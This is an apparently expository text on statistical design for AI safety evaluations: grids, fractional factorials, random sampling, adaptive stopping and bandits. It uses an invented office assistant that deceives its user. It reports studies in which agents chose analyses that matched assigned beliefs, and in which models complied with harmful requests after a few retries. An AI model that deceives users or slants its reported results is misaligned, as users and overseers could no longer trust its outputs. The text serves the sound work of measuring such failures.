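Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about a financial market, for $1,558. The agents disagreed for much the same reasons as people do. On one hypothesis, whether an agent measured trading volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the results. But the agents considered a narrower range of methods than human research teams had, and the two Claude models consistently differed in the methods they chose. The agents agreed much more after seeing the five top-rated reports,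 largely because they imitated those reports. So agents may extend one evaluator's list of settings, but 150 agents from one company are a poor substitute for a varied group of people. Evaluators who use agents should probably choose models from several developers and keep each agent from seeing the others' proposals.

Agents are also easy to steer. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. All received the same data and instruction to be rigorous. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The reported results tended to match the assigned beliefs, and on the immigration question the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap among human researchers. A gap remained even after the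 researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. Reviewing the reports would not have caught this, since 86% passed another AI model's check for serious errors.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that beliefs alone had less effect. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models and three data sets. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed the results modestly, and telling them to look for support changed the results much more. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the data set. The findings may differ because Miao and colleagues had their agents work through ten rounds and choose among 100 results, which gave a mild belief more opportunities to influence the outcome.

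The timing in Miao and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation. In the first round, before the agents had seen any results, the two sides' results were nearly identical. The gap grew from round to round, and again when the agents chose what to report. This suggests that evaluators could guard against the problem by having agents propose all the options before anyone sees a result, then giving them no say in which ones to report.

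Gao and Xiao built another system with a similar separation. One agent lists the choices in a published study, and another screens them against Simonsohn and colleagues' criteria before any estimate exists. They applied it to ten studies from a management journal, for tens of dollars per study. In three, the screening agent rejected the study's own headline choice. The agent may have been right, but people should check its judgements too. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts given to the agents, which would at least let readers see whether someone had asked for a particular answer.

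Miao and colleagues also propose calculating how extreme a reported claim is among the results of many agents' analyses. By this measure, 13.5% of the human analyses in the immigration study were among the most extreme 5%. But if agents overlook methods that people use, some reasonable human results will look more extreme than they should. The same would apply to safety tests if an evaluator compared a reported rate only with results from set-ups that agents had thought of.

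### Can a grid hide the evaluator's bias?

A sceptic might object that a grid only moves the bias from the choice of one set-up to the choice of options. A developer who wants a low deception rate can keep a wording that gave 25% and add several mild ones to lower the average. A critic who wants a high rate can add wordings that are more likely to elicit deception.

The choice of settings can bias the results, but publishing the grid makes that bias easier to find and undo. Readers can see every option and its result, which they can't do when a paper reports only a single rate. If they think four mild wordings amount to one, they can combine them and recalculate.

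Preregistration gives some further protection against choosing options because of their results. The evaluator deposits a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. For a grid, the plan should contain the claim, the exact text of every prompt, the excluded combinations with reasons, the scoring rules, the weights and the number of repeats. Gringras preregistered hypotheses, prompts, scoring rules and exclusion rules, and discarded the data from an early pilot that was only meant to check the software.

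But Del Giudice and Gangestad note that a preregistered analysis may still be unrepresentative of the reasonable alternatives. An evaluator can register a biased grid, or one shaped by informal trials that the plan omits.

Plans can also be wrong. Gringras's registered sycophancy questions turned out to be factual questions about AI that didn't test for sycophancy, so Gringras replaced them through an addendum and kept the originals as a comparison. A report should label each option as registered or added later and give results with and without the additions, so that readers can judge whether a correction also made the results look better.

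The evaluator could counter a one-sided list by letting someone with the opposite interest add options before registration. A developer testing its own model might invite an outside critic, and neither could remove the other's options without giving a written reason based on the claim. Both could still overlook a choice, so the plan should set aside some of the budget for options that someone thinks of only after reading the first transcripts.

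## Running a balanced or random part of the grid

Once the list of options is settled, the evaluator has to decide how many of the configurations to run. The number of runs multiplies across models and tasks as well as factors. *SINGED* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that produce correct outputs also work safely, crossed six models, 12 task instances, three depths of evidence and two policies, and ran each of the 432 combinations once. Fifty repeats of each would have taken 21,600 runs.

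The four basic plans are to run the full grid, change one factor at a time from a baseline, run a balanced fraction of the cells, or draw cells at random. The table compares them for the invented office-agent example, assuming the assistant deceives its user in about 10% of runs. A main effect is the difference in the deception rate between a factor's two options, averaged over the other factors.

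| Plan | Cells | Repeats per cell | Transcripts | Cost | Standard error of a main effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 64 | 50 | 3,200 | $1,280 | 1.1 |
| Half fraction | 32 | 50 | 1,600 | $640 | 1.5 |
| Quarter fraction | 16 | 50 | 800 | $320 | 2.1 |
| Random cells | 16 | 50 | 800 | $320 | 2.1 or more |
| One factor at a time | 7 | 114 | 798 | $319 | 4.0 |
| Full grid, fewer repeats | 64 | 12 | 768 | $307 | 2.2 |

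For the same money, the quarter fraction is almost twice as precise as changing one factor at a time, because every transcript helps estimate the effect of every factor. For each factor, 400 of its 800 transcripts use the first option and 400 use the second, so the standard error is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 2.1 points. Changing one factor at a time takes seven configurations, a baseline and one for each factor. Each comparison uses two of the seven, with about 114 transcripts each, so the standard error is 4.0 points. Giving the baseline extra repeats would lower this to 3.7 at best. Reaching 2.1 points with equal repeats would take 2,800 transcripts and cost $1,120.

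If the evaluator pays only for transcripts, running all 64 cells 12 times each costs slightly less than the quarter fraction, estimates main effects about equally well and leaves no combination out. But each cell's own rate is less certain, with a standard error of 8.7 percentage points instead of 4.2. Fractions make more sense when each new cell requires extra work, such as building a test environment or having people check a prompt, or when the grid has more cells than the evaluator can afford to run even once.

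### What changing one factor at a time misses

Besides being imprecise, this plan measures each effect only at the baseline. A comparison made there may not hold at other settings if the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the option chosen for another.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model. Adding one of them, an attention gate, to the unmodified model lowered its loss (a measure of prediction error) by 0.019. But on average the gate added little to models that had some of the other changes. Averaged over 16 combinations of the five changes, it raised the loss by 0.0018, which was within the margin of error.

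Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, found a similar problem in systems that look up documents before answering a question. Measuring the three best changes to the retrieval stage separately predicted a 47% improvement in finding the right documents, but a system with all three improved by 17%. For faithfulness, meaning whether the answer sticks to the documents, separate measurements predicted a 28% gain and the best full system gained 32%. Separate measurements can therefore be a good guide, but evaluators have to run combinations to find out whether they are. In a safety test, six separate comparisons could all look reassuring even though the assistant often deceives in a combination nobody ran.

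### How a fraction works

A fractional factorial design is a balanced subset of the grid. To build one, the evaluator codes each factor's first option as −1 and its second as +1. For the half fraction, they list all 32 combinations of A to E and set F to the product ABCDE. For the quarter fraction, they list the 16 combinations of A to D and set E = ABC and F = BCD.

The table shows the eight short-context cells of the quarter fraction. The other eight are the same except that the context is long and F has the opposite sign.

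| A: reason | B: wording | C: tool format | D: context | E: budget | F: user | A × B | C × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| + | − | − | − | + | − | − | − |
| − | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| + | + | − | − | − | + | + | + |
| − | − | + | − | + | + | + | + |
| + | − | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| − | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| + | + | + | − | + | − | + | + |

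The last two columns are identical because E = ABC. That makes CE equal to ABC², which is AB because C² is always 1. To measure the interaction of A and B, the evaluator compares the cells where their product is + with the cells where it is −. The comparison for C and E uses the same two groups of cells. If the second wording made the assistant respond more strongly to a reason to deceive, the evaluator couldn't distinguish this from the reasoning budget mattering more with plain-text tools.

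Effects that a design cannot separate are called aliases. The evaluator measures only their sum, so two large interactions with opposite signs could cancel out and appear to have no effect. As Sengupta points out, repeating the runs measures that sum more precisely but doesn't solve this problem.

The products ABCE, BCDF and ADEF equal + in every cell of this fraction. NCSS's *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a software manual, gives the same three products for its own example. Multiplying any effect by each product gives that effect's aliases. A's aliases are the interactions BCE, DEF and ABCDF, so its main effect is aliased with three-factor interactions but not with two-factor ones.

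The resolution of a design is the number of letters in the shortest such product, usually written as a Roman numeral. Box and Hunter (1961) introduced it for designs with two options per factor, and Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, review the idea along with later extensions. The most common resolutions are:

- III: main effects can have two-factor interactions as aliases.
- IV: main effects are clear of two-factor interactions, but these can be aliases of each other.
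- V: main effects and two-factor interactions are all clear of one another.

The quarter fraction has resolution IV. In the half fraction, the only such product is ABCDEF, so its resolution is VI. The half fraction aliases A × B with the four-factor interaction CDEF, which evaluators can usually assume is small. SAS's manual *The FACTEX Procedure* recommends resolution V if the budget allows it and IV otherwise, with further runs if an ambiguous interaction turns out to matter.

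### Keeping matched pairs

In this example, both fractions break up the pairs of cells that differ only in factor A. In the half fraction, switching A also switches F, and in the quarter fraction it also switches E, so the matching cell is never in the set. The evaluator can still estimate the main effect of A, but cannot calculate the difference for any of the 32 pairs.

The solution is to take a fraction of the combinations of the other five factors and run each one both with and without the reason. Setting F = BCDE gives 16 pairs in 32 cells, for the same $640 as the half fraction. The resolution drops from VI to V, which still keeps all main effects and two-factor interactions separate from one another.

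Setting E = BC and F = BD gives eight pairs in 16 cells and costs $320. The main effect of A and all its two-factor interactions, including A × B, are then free of other two-factor interactions. The main effects of the nuisance factors are not. For example, the main effect of wording is aliased with C × E and D × F. An evaluator who mainly wants to know about A should probably accept this, even though the overall resolution is only III.

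Software that looks for the highest resolution will not suggest such a design. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* shows a function that returns E = BCD and F = ACD for six factors in 16 runs at resolution IV. The resulting design also contains no matched pairs for A.

An evaluator who has run the standard quarter can repair it by running a second quarter with E = −ABC and F = BCD. With all 32 cells, the evaluator can separate A × B from C × E, and every cell has its missing partner.

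### Factors with unequal numbers of options

Multiplying signs works for factors with two options, but many factors have three or more. Orthogonal arrays extend the same balance to them. An array has one row per run and one column per factor. It has strength t if, for any t factors, every combination of their options appears equally often. The quarter fraction above has strength three, because all eight combinations of any three factors appear twice each.

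Lin and Stufken give a 12-run array of strength two for four factors with two options each and one factor with three. The full grid would have 48 cells. If the office-agent evaluator wanted to test three wordings and could hold one of the other factors constant, running 12 cells would cost $240, compared with $960 for the full grid.

Arrays like this can have partial aliases, where an interaction distorts a main effect but can still be partly separated from it. In another 12-run array, which handles up to 11 two-option factors, Lin and Stufken find a correlation of 1/3 between one factor and the interaction of two others. Partial aliasing is less harmful than complete aliasing but harder to keep track of.

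Arrays exist only for certain numbers of runs and options. A D-optimal design gives up exact balance so that the evaluator can run a subset of whatever size the budget allows. The evaluator first lists the effects to estimate, which define a matrix **X** with one row per run and one column per quantity to estimate. A computer then searches for the set of rows that maximizes the determinant of **X**ᵀ**X**, which minimizes the joint uncertainty of the estimates. Because the search depends on the listed effects, a design that is optimal for main effects may be useless for estimating interactions.

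Levy and colleagues used this method for eight factors with two to five options each, or

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 30,720

combinations. They estimated that running them all would cost about $600,000 and take 40,000 hours of GPU time. Estimating an overall mean, all main effects and all two-factor interactions requires 232 coefficients, so they chose 242 runs, starting from a random subset and swapping rows until no swap improved it.

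Levy and colleagues completed only 167 of the 242 runs. Twelve failed on time limits, and they dropped 63 that used GraphRAG, a method that organises the documents as a graph. This left fewer runs than coefficients. Only 113 configurations had data for the planned joint test of all interactions on faithfulness, so they could not run it and tested the interactions one pair at a time instead. An evaluator who might lose a third of the runs should plan for many more than ten spare ones.

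The decision to drop GraphRAG is also questionable. It was based on a separate test of four configurations, which showed no gain in retrieval and did not measure faithfulness. The same paper warns against relying on isolated tests and finds that retrieval and faithfulness are essentially unrelated. A better reason for dropping GraphRAG was that processing the documents took about 14 hours for each combination.

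One interaction stood out in the pairwise tests, accounting for about 20% of the variation in faithfulness left after the main effects. Levy and colleagues followed up by running all 20 combinations of the two factors three times each, and the interaction then accounted for 3.3%. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the largest of 28 estimates is often too large. Running a small full grid of the factors involved is a good way to check an interaction found by running only part of the grid.

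### Prompts with a fixed number of parts

Some grids have a constraint that rules out ordinary fractions. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) studied prompts that contain exactly three of 15 possible instructions, such as to think step by step or to double-check the answer. An ordinary two-option fraction would break this constraint because it includes each instruction in half of the runs, an average of 7.5 per prompt. There are 455 possible prompts with exactly three instructions, and the budget allowed 21 of them.

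The method searches for a set of prompts in which each instruction appears about equally often, as does each pair of instructions. With 21 prompts of three instructions, each instruction appears 4.2 times on average. Each prompt contains three pairs, so the set covers at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The design can therefore screen individual instructions but gives little information about interactions between them.

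Xie and colleagues tested it on school maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using 200 problems per prompt. They first ran a pilot to adjust the balance between their two criteria. In the adjusted designs, the largest standard error was at most 1.37 times the smallest, compared with 2.87 times in a random design. With every adjusted design, they found that the instructions to set up equations and to organise the information in a table were both harmful.

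The advantage largely disappeared on new problems. For each design, Xie and colleagues combined the three instructions that had looked most helpful. The combinations from two of the three adjusted designs improved accuracy by 1.8 and 1.1 points, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.3, and the combination from the random design also improved it by 1.1 points. Xie and colleagues attribute the random design's success to luck because its first-stage evidence was weak, but the adjusted designs' gains could also be luck. The model already solved about 83% of the problems with no added instructions, which left little room for improvement. Safety tests have the same difficulty when failures are rare, because a factor cannot much reduce a failure rate that is already close to zero.

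### Drawing cells at random

A random sample requires no assumptions about which interactions are small. The evaluator lists the admissible cells, draws some with equal probability (or with the weights chosen for the grid) and runs them. The average of their results estimates the average over the whole grid, and the evaluator can draw more cells later without disturbing the design.

Random samples are also useful for finding bad cells. Each draw from a large grid misses the worst 5% of cells with probability 0.95, so *n* draws all miss them with probability 0.95ⁿ. For 59 draws this is 4.8%, which means 59 random cells have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5%. The number of draws needed is the same for a grid of 30,720 cells as for one of three million. A 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 1% requires 299 draws.

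Small grids benefit much less. The worst 5% of the office-agent grid is about three cells, and the evaluator would have to run 40 of the 64 cells to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Small samples can also be unbalanced. If the evaluator draws 16 of the 64 cells, the chance that a given factor is split evenly between its two options is less than one in four. Two factors may also vary together in the sample, which makes their effects hard to separate.

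D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled a very large grid in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The benchmark, DigiWorld, tests agents that operate mobile apps through the screen in 387 task scenarios. Each scenario had more than 8,000 configurations on average, differing in details such as the amounts and names in the task, the data in the app, its visual theme and the starting screen. They sampled from these configurations and reported 7,740 runs per model, or 20 per scenario. The paper is unclear about how they divided these runs. It describes 20 runs per sampled configuration, which would leave only one configuration per scenario, but it also compares configurations within scenarios.

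A separate experiment by D'Oro and colleagues showed how testing a single configuration can mislead. They recorded a leading model's successful actions and replayed them with a script that took no input from the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark whose tasks always start from the same state, the script succeeded in 71.1% of tasks and the model in 70.6%. On DigiWorld, the script succeeded in 6.9% and the model in 45.7%. More repeats on OSWorld would have measured the script's success rate more precisely but would not have revealed that it ignored the screen.

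The uncertainty estimate also has to account for the sampling of cells. In simulations based on their results, D'Oro and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals calculated only from variation between repeats contained the true value 17% of the time. Adding variation between configurations raised this to 56%, and then adding variation between scenarios raised it to 95%.

### More cells or more repeats?

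With a fixed number of runs *T*, an evaluator can run many cells a few times or a few cells many times. Let σ_b² be the variance of the true rates between cells and σ_w² the variance between repeats within a cell. If every cell gets *R* repeats, the variance of the estimated average over a large grid is

(*R*σ_b² + σ_w²) / *T*.

This is smallest when *R* = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for prompts and responses, which is to use each prompt once if new prompts are free.

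Suppose the office-agent grid were much larger, with an average deception rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 8 points across the cells' true rates. Running 16 random cells 50 times each would estimate the average with a standard error of 2.2 points. Running 800 random cells once each would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points.

Survey researchers express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks that contain groups of related problems. In the office-agent case, ρ is 0.0064 / 0.09, or about 0.07, and the design effect for 50 repeats is about 4.5. The 800 transcripts from 16 cells therefore give only about as much precision as 180 transcripts from separate cells.

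Repeats make more sense when new cells are expensive. The best number is

*R* = √[(σ_w² / σ_b²) × (cost of a new cell / cost of a run)].

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) used this kind of calculation for coding tests and found that repeats become worthwhile once adding a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. Coding problems differ greatly in difficulty, which favours adding new problems over repeating old ones. In the office-agent case, the noise within a cell is larger relative to the differences between cells. At $0.40 per run, the best number of repeats would be about 13 if each new cell cost $5 to set up, and 50 if it cost about $77.

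Test questions also use calls from the same budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a fixed number of calls between questions, prompt wordings and repeats on a general knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan added new questions first, then new wordings once all 200 questions were in use. At that point, a plan with only one wording could not reduce its error any further.

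A few repeats are still useful for measuring noise. Sengupta first ran each combination once and estimated the noise by assuming that most effects were close to zero. After running each combination a second time, Sengupta found that the noise was only about a sixth of that estimate and detected several effects previously attributed to chance.

The right split also depends on whether the claim is about an average or about particular prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge model classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority verdict of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, rising to 95.1% with three responses and 97.8% with ten. At a fixed temperature, a single response matched the majority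 of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

These figures make small samples look somewhat more reliable than they are, because the responses being checked also counted toward the majority verdict. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the figures don't imply that an overall refusal rate based on single runs is off by 7.5 points. One run per prompt is a reasonable way to estimate a model's average refusal rate, but a poor way to identify which prompts it reliably refuses.

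A majority verdict can also hide the failures that matter most, because a model that refuses a request 19 times and complies once counts as refusing it. Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs had at least one compliant response. Larsen calculated that, for half of these pairs, a user would need no more than about two attempts on average to get a harmful answer.

### Rare failures and cells that cannot run

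Very rare failures take many runs to find, however the cells are chosen. If an assistant deceives in one run out of 1,000 in every configuration, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Failures that depend on particular options are easier to find, but the two plans differ in how reliably they include those options. The quarter fraction includes every combination of options from any three factors, in two cells each. A random sample of 16 cells would include a given combination of three options only about 91% of the time. With four factors, the fraction can miss some combinations entirely. ADEF equals + in every cell, so half of the 16 combinations of reason, context length, reasoning budget and user never occur. If the assistant deceives only under one of the missing combinations, the evaluator will never see it, however many repeats they run. A random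 sample has some chance of including that combination.

An evaluator can also run a bad cell and still miss the failure. Suppose 5% of the cells in a large grid have a deception rate of 40% and the rest have none. Running 59 random cells five times each would give about a 94% chance of seeing at least one deception. Running 295 random cells once each would raise that chance to more than 99% with the same number of runs. But a single run that shows deception tells the evaluator only that the cell can fail, and finding out how often would take more runs of that cell (see "Letting early results decide where to spend the remaining runs").

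Some cells may be impossible to run, and dropping them from a fraction can unbalance it. Suppose the plain-text tools cannot handle long contexts. Four of the quarter fraction's 16 cells combine plain text with long contexts, and dropping them leaves plain text paired only with short contexts. Comparing the tool formats then partly compares context lengths. It is better to remove impossible cells from the grid first, then choose a D-optimal or random set from what remains.

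D'Oro and colleagues did this automatically before testing any agent. Their software checked that each task was possible (for example, that an account held enough money for a transfer) and that the task's details matched the data in the app. It also excluded tasks that were already complete at the start. A deception test needs a similar check that the assistant has something to lie about, because the assistant will appear perfectly honest in any cell where it has no opportunity to deceive.

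If a cell fails after the runs have started, the evaluator should retry it and, if it still fails, report it as missing and give the reason. Replacing it with a neighbouring cell that works could hide that a whole region of the grid has no data.

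## Letting early results decide where to spend the remaining runs

The plans so far settle every run in advance. In an adaptive design, the results so far decide where the next runs go or when to stop. If one configuration of the office assistant has behaved honestly 40 times in a row and another has deceived its user in three of five runs, the next $0.40 will probably teach the evaluator more in the second one. But a design that works well for one aim can work badly for another, so the evaluator has to choose the aim first:

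- To estimate the whole outcome distribution, spread the runs over many cells and stop when the estimates are precise enough.
- To find the worst configurations, run every cell a few times and then go back to those that look bad.
- To show that a rate stays below a limit, draw cells at random according to the grid's weights and stop once the interval is clear of the limit.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

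Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, sets out a stopping rule for tests of AI programming tools. The evaluator chooses a minimum sample, a maximum width for the confidence interval and a budget in tokens. For each configuration, the rule then works as follows:

1. Run the configuration the minimum number of times.
2. Estimate the rate and calculate its 95% confidence interval.
3. Stop if the interval is narrow enough or the runs have used up the budget.
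4. Otherwise, run the configuration once more and return to step 2.

The width is the full distance between the two ends, so a target of plus or minus 5 points means a width of 10.

The rule saves runs because rates near 0% or 100% take fewer repeats to estimate to a given precision than rates near 50%. The textbook formula for the number of repeats needed for an interval of plus or minus 5 points is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05², which gives about 385 at a rate of 50% but only 73 at 5%. An evaluator who doesn't know the rates has to either plan for 385 repeats everywhere or use early results to set the number.

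For yes-or-no outcomes, Ortin uses the Wilson interval, which works better near 0% and 100%. After 30 honest runs and no deceptive ones, the textbook interval has a width of zero, so the rule would stop and report a rate of exactly 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11.4%, so the rule continues to the 35th honest run. With the Wilson interval, the two figures above become 381 and 83. If 56 cells of the office-agent grid had a rate of 5% and the other eight had 50%, running every cell 381 times would take 24,384 runs and cost $9,754. Stopping each cell when it reached the target would take roughly 7,700 runs and cost about $3,080.

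Ortin demonstrated the rule on two models and a set of 164 programming problems, counting each pass through the whole set as one observation. The steadier model stopped at the minimum of 30 passes, and the other needed 67. The steadier model's interval was already narrower than the target, so a lower minimum might have saved more passes.

A fixed interval width works less well for rare behaviour. At a measured rate of 5%, the interval that satisfies the rule runs from about 2% to 12%. A company would probably want to know whether the true rate is closer to 2% or 12%, so the evaluator should set a narrower target or test the rate against a limit.

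### Checking the results after every run

An ordinary 95% interval is reliable only if the sample size was chosen in advance, but Ortin's rule recalculates the interval after every run. With checks at ten evenly spaced points, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is safer than stopping on a favourable result, because the evaluator isn't waiting for a particular answer. But at low rates the interval is narrowest when the estimate is lowest, so a lucky streak of honest runs can end the test early.

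The remedy is a confidence sequence, which *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes as a series of intervals whose guarantee holds at every point at once. With a 95% sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. The evaluator can therefore check the results after every run and stop at any time, for any reason.

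An evaluator can build such a sequence by imagining a gambler who bets against a candidate rate. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the assistant deceives its user in less than 10% of runs. The gambler starts with $1, gains 5% on each honest run and loses 45% on each deceptive one. If the true rate were exactly 10%, gains and losses would cancel out on average, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. At higher rates, the gambler would lose money on average. So if the true rate is 10% or more, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches $20, the evaluator can rule out rates of 10% or more with 95% confidence.

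This takes 62 honest runs in a row, and each deceptive run cancels the gambler's gains from about 12 honest ones. If the evaluator had fixed the number of runs in advance, 29 honest runs and no deceptive ones would have been enough. In this example, being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

Cruder confidence sequences need far more samples. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a study of how to test explanations of neural networks, compared a betting method with one that uses only the number of samples and the range of possible scores. When every sample scored perfectly, the betting method needed 64 samples to show that the true score was at least 90%, and the cruder method needed 889.

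*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stopping rule for testing a rate against a limit. The test passes when the whole interval is at or below the limit, fails when the whole interval is above it, and otherwise continues. The evaluator should also set a maximum number of runs, because a rate very close to the limit could keep the test going almost indefinitely.

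The evaluator has to state whether the limit applies to the grid's average or to every cell. With the bets above, 62 honest runs from randomly drawn cells would show that the average is below 10%, for about $25. Showing that every cell is below 10% would take at least 62 runs in each of the 64 cells, or 3,968 runs for $1,587. If some cells fail and the evaluator wants to list those that pass, there are 64 chances to list one wrongly. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of comparisons, which raises the requirement to 147 honest runs in a row per cell.

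*CELEUS* (2026) divides its error allowance between two steps. The first estimates the average over a pool of test cases from only some of them, and the second generalises from the pool to a wider population. The second step requires the pool to be a random sample of that population. A grid of hand-picked options is not a random sample, so its results can't be extended beyond the grid this way.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it with each result. The updated belief depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't affect it. That belief is justified if evaluators accept the prior, but there is no guarantee that 95% of the intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate.

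### Returning to the cells that look bad

Bandit methods are named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In a common version, Thompson sampling, the evaluator keeps a probability distribution for each cell's deception rate. To choose the next run, they draw one random value from each distribution, run the cell with the highest value and update that cell's distribution with the result. Cells with high estimated deception rates get most of the runs, but cells with little data still get some because their wide distributions sometimes produce the highest value.

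Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, used bandits to estimate something slightly different, the number of prompts on which a model behaves as desired more than, say, 95% of the time. Each run goes to the prompt expected to most reduce the uncertainty about that number. On two small sets of agent tasks (15 and 27 tasks), their best method used 43% to 44% fewer runs than giving every prompt the same number of runs.

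On 100 harmful requests, the method saved no runs at a threshold of 95%, but it saved 54% to 84% of the runs at thresholds of 80% or less. The model refused most of the requests almost every time. Starting from a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a request's refusal rate exceeds 95%, but only 13 to be equally sure that it exceeds 80%. The lower threshold therefore leaves more of the budget for the doubtful requests.

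Kher and colleagues also estimate how the model behaves on its worst prompt, but they treat prompts as unrelated, which can exaggerate the danger when data are scarce. Suppose the office assistant behaves honestly in all five runs of each of the 64 cells. With a separate uniform prior for each cell, there would be an even chance that the worst cell's deception rate is above 53%, even though all 320 runs were honest. A statistical model that uses each cell's results to help estimate the others would give a more sensible answer.

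The same methods can search for good prompts instead of bad ones. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) reports an advantage over equal allocation at every budget tested, but some gains were small. With 30 prompts and one small model on a summarisation test, the better of two bandit methods improved the main measure by 2% to 4%.

A simple two-stage plan can achieve much of the saving by running every cell a few times, then rerunning only those that showed deception. Suppose eight cells of the office-agent grid have a deception rate of 40% and the rest have a rate of zero. Running all 64 cells ten times costs $256 and has a 95% chance of showing at least one deception in each of the eight. Running those eight another 50 times costs $160. The total is $416, compared with $1,280 for 50 repeats everywhere. But if the eight cells had a rate of only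 5%, each would have a 60% chance of showing no deception in the first stage, and the evaluator would then not run it again.

### Running the cells that are hardest to predict

Active learning uses a statistical model to predict the result of each possible run, then chooses the runs whose results are hardest to predict. In the office-agent example, a regression on the six factors could predict the deception rate in cells that the evaluator hasn't run yet.

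*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a small language model to choose test questions for larger models. Across many settings, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with choosing questions at random.

Hsu and Shekhar got less encouraging results. They used earlier models' answers to predict which questions a new model would get right, then compared several ways of choosing questions on simulated data. No method was best throughout, and choosing at random was often competitive. The intervals shrank more slowly when the new model differed a lot from the earlier ones. This is a serious drawback for safety tests, because a new model may fail in ways that earlier models did not.

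### Estimating the whole distribution from a sparse table

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which runs a small part of a large table and predicts the rest. The table has a row for each prompt template and a column for each test question. PromptEval chooses entries so that every template, and every question, gets about the same number of runs. It then fits the model

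P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)),

where θᵢ measures how much template *i* helps and βⱼ how hard question *j* is. To estimate a template's score, it adds the correct answers observed to the predicted probabilities for the questions not run, then divides by the number of questions. Sorting the scores gives the median and other quantiles.

With 100 templates on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, PromptEval estimated these quantiles accurately using as many runs as two to four single-template evaluations. Extreme quantiles needed more runs than those in the middle of the distribution, and PromptEval's advantage over simple averages shrank with only 20 templates.

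Both limits matter for safety tests, which often focus on the extremes and may use grids with few options per factor. The method is also limited by its formula, which assumes that a template shifts the odds by the same factor on every question. Under that assumption, a wording that raises the deception rate from 10% to 23% on one task would raise it from 50% to 73% on another. A wording that triggers deception in only one task doesn't fit this pattern, so the predictions would tend to smooth out the failure. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) introduced the basic estimator in *tinyBenchmarks* and had already warned that it becomes less accurate when the model fits badly.

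PromptEval's basic sampling plan doesn't change as results come in, so it is closer to the fixed designs than to a bandit. But Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues also combined the model with a procedure that drops weak templates round by round and found better prompts than an earlier bandit method did.

*N²* (2025), a later software package, instead shares information between models and subjects with similar results to fill gaps in a table of 15 models and 57 MMLU subjects. It recovered the distributions of scores across prompts when 30% of the table was missing.

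In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimate the distribution of success rates directly. They assume that each prompt's true rate comes from a mixture of up to four beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1) and that chance also affects the observed number of successes. Their average error was 46% lower than that of a version of PromptEval that uses no extra information about the prompts. With 300 observed entries on MMLU, their error was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for that version. A version of PromptEval that uses such information was more accurate than their method on one benchmark, and on MMLU when more entries were observed.

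The new method would suit the office-agent grid, because it needs only the number of runs and deceptions in each cell. If every cell had a true rate of 10%, the fitted distribution should cluster near 10% rather than spread out because of noise. However, the distribution alone shows how common bad cells are without identifying them. The experiments varied only the prompts and measured accuracy, so it is unclear how well the method would handle a grid of safety factors.

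### When adaptive sampling costs more

Asiaee compared adaptive and random sampling in July 2026, using simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each sample, the study swapped some internal values between two images, in both the original network and a simplified one, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. Fidelity is the share of samples in which they agreed.

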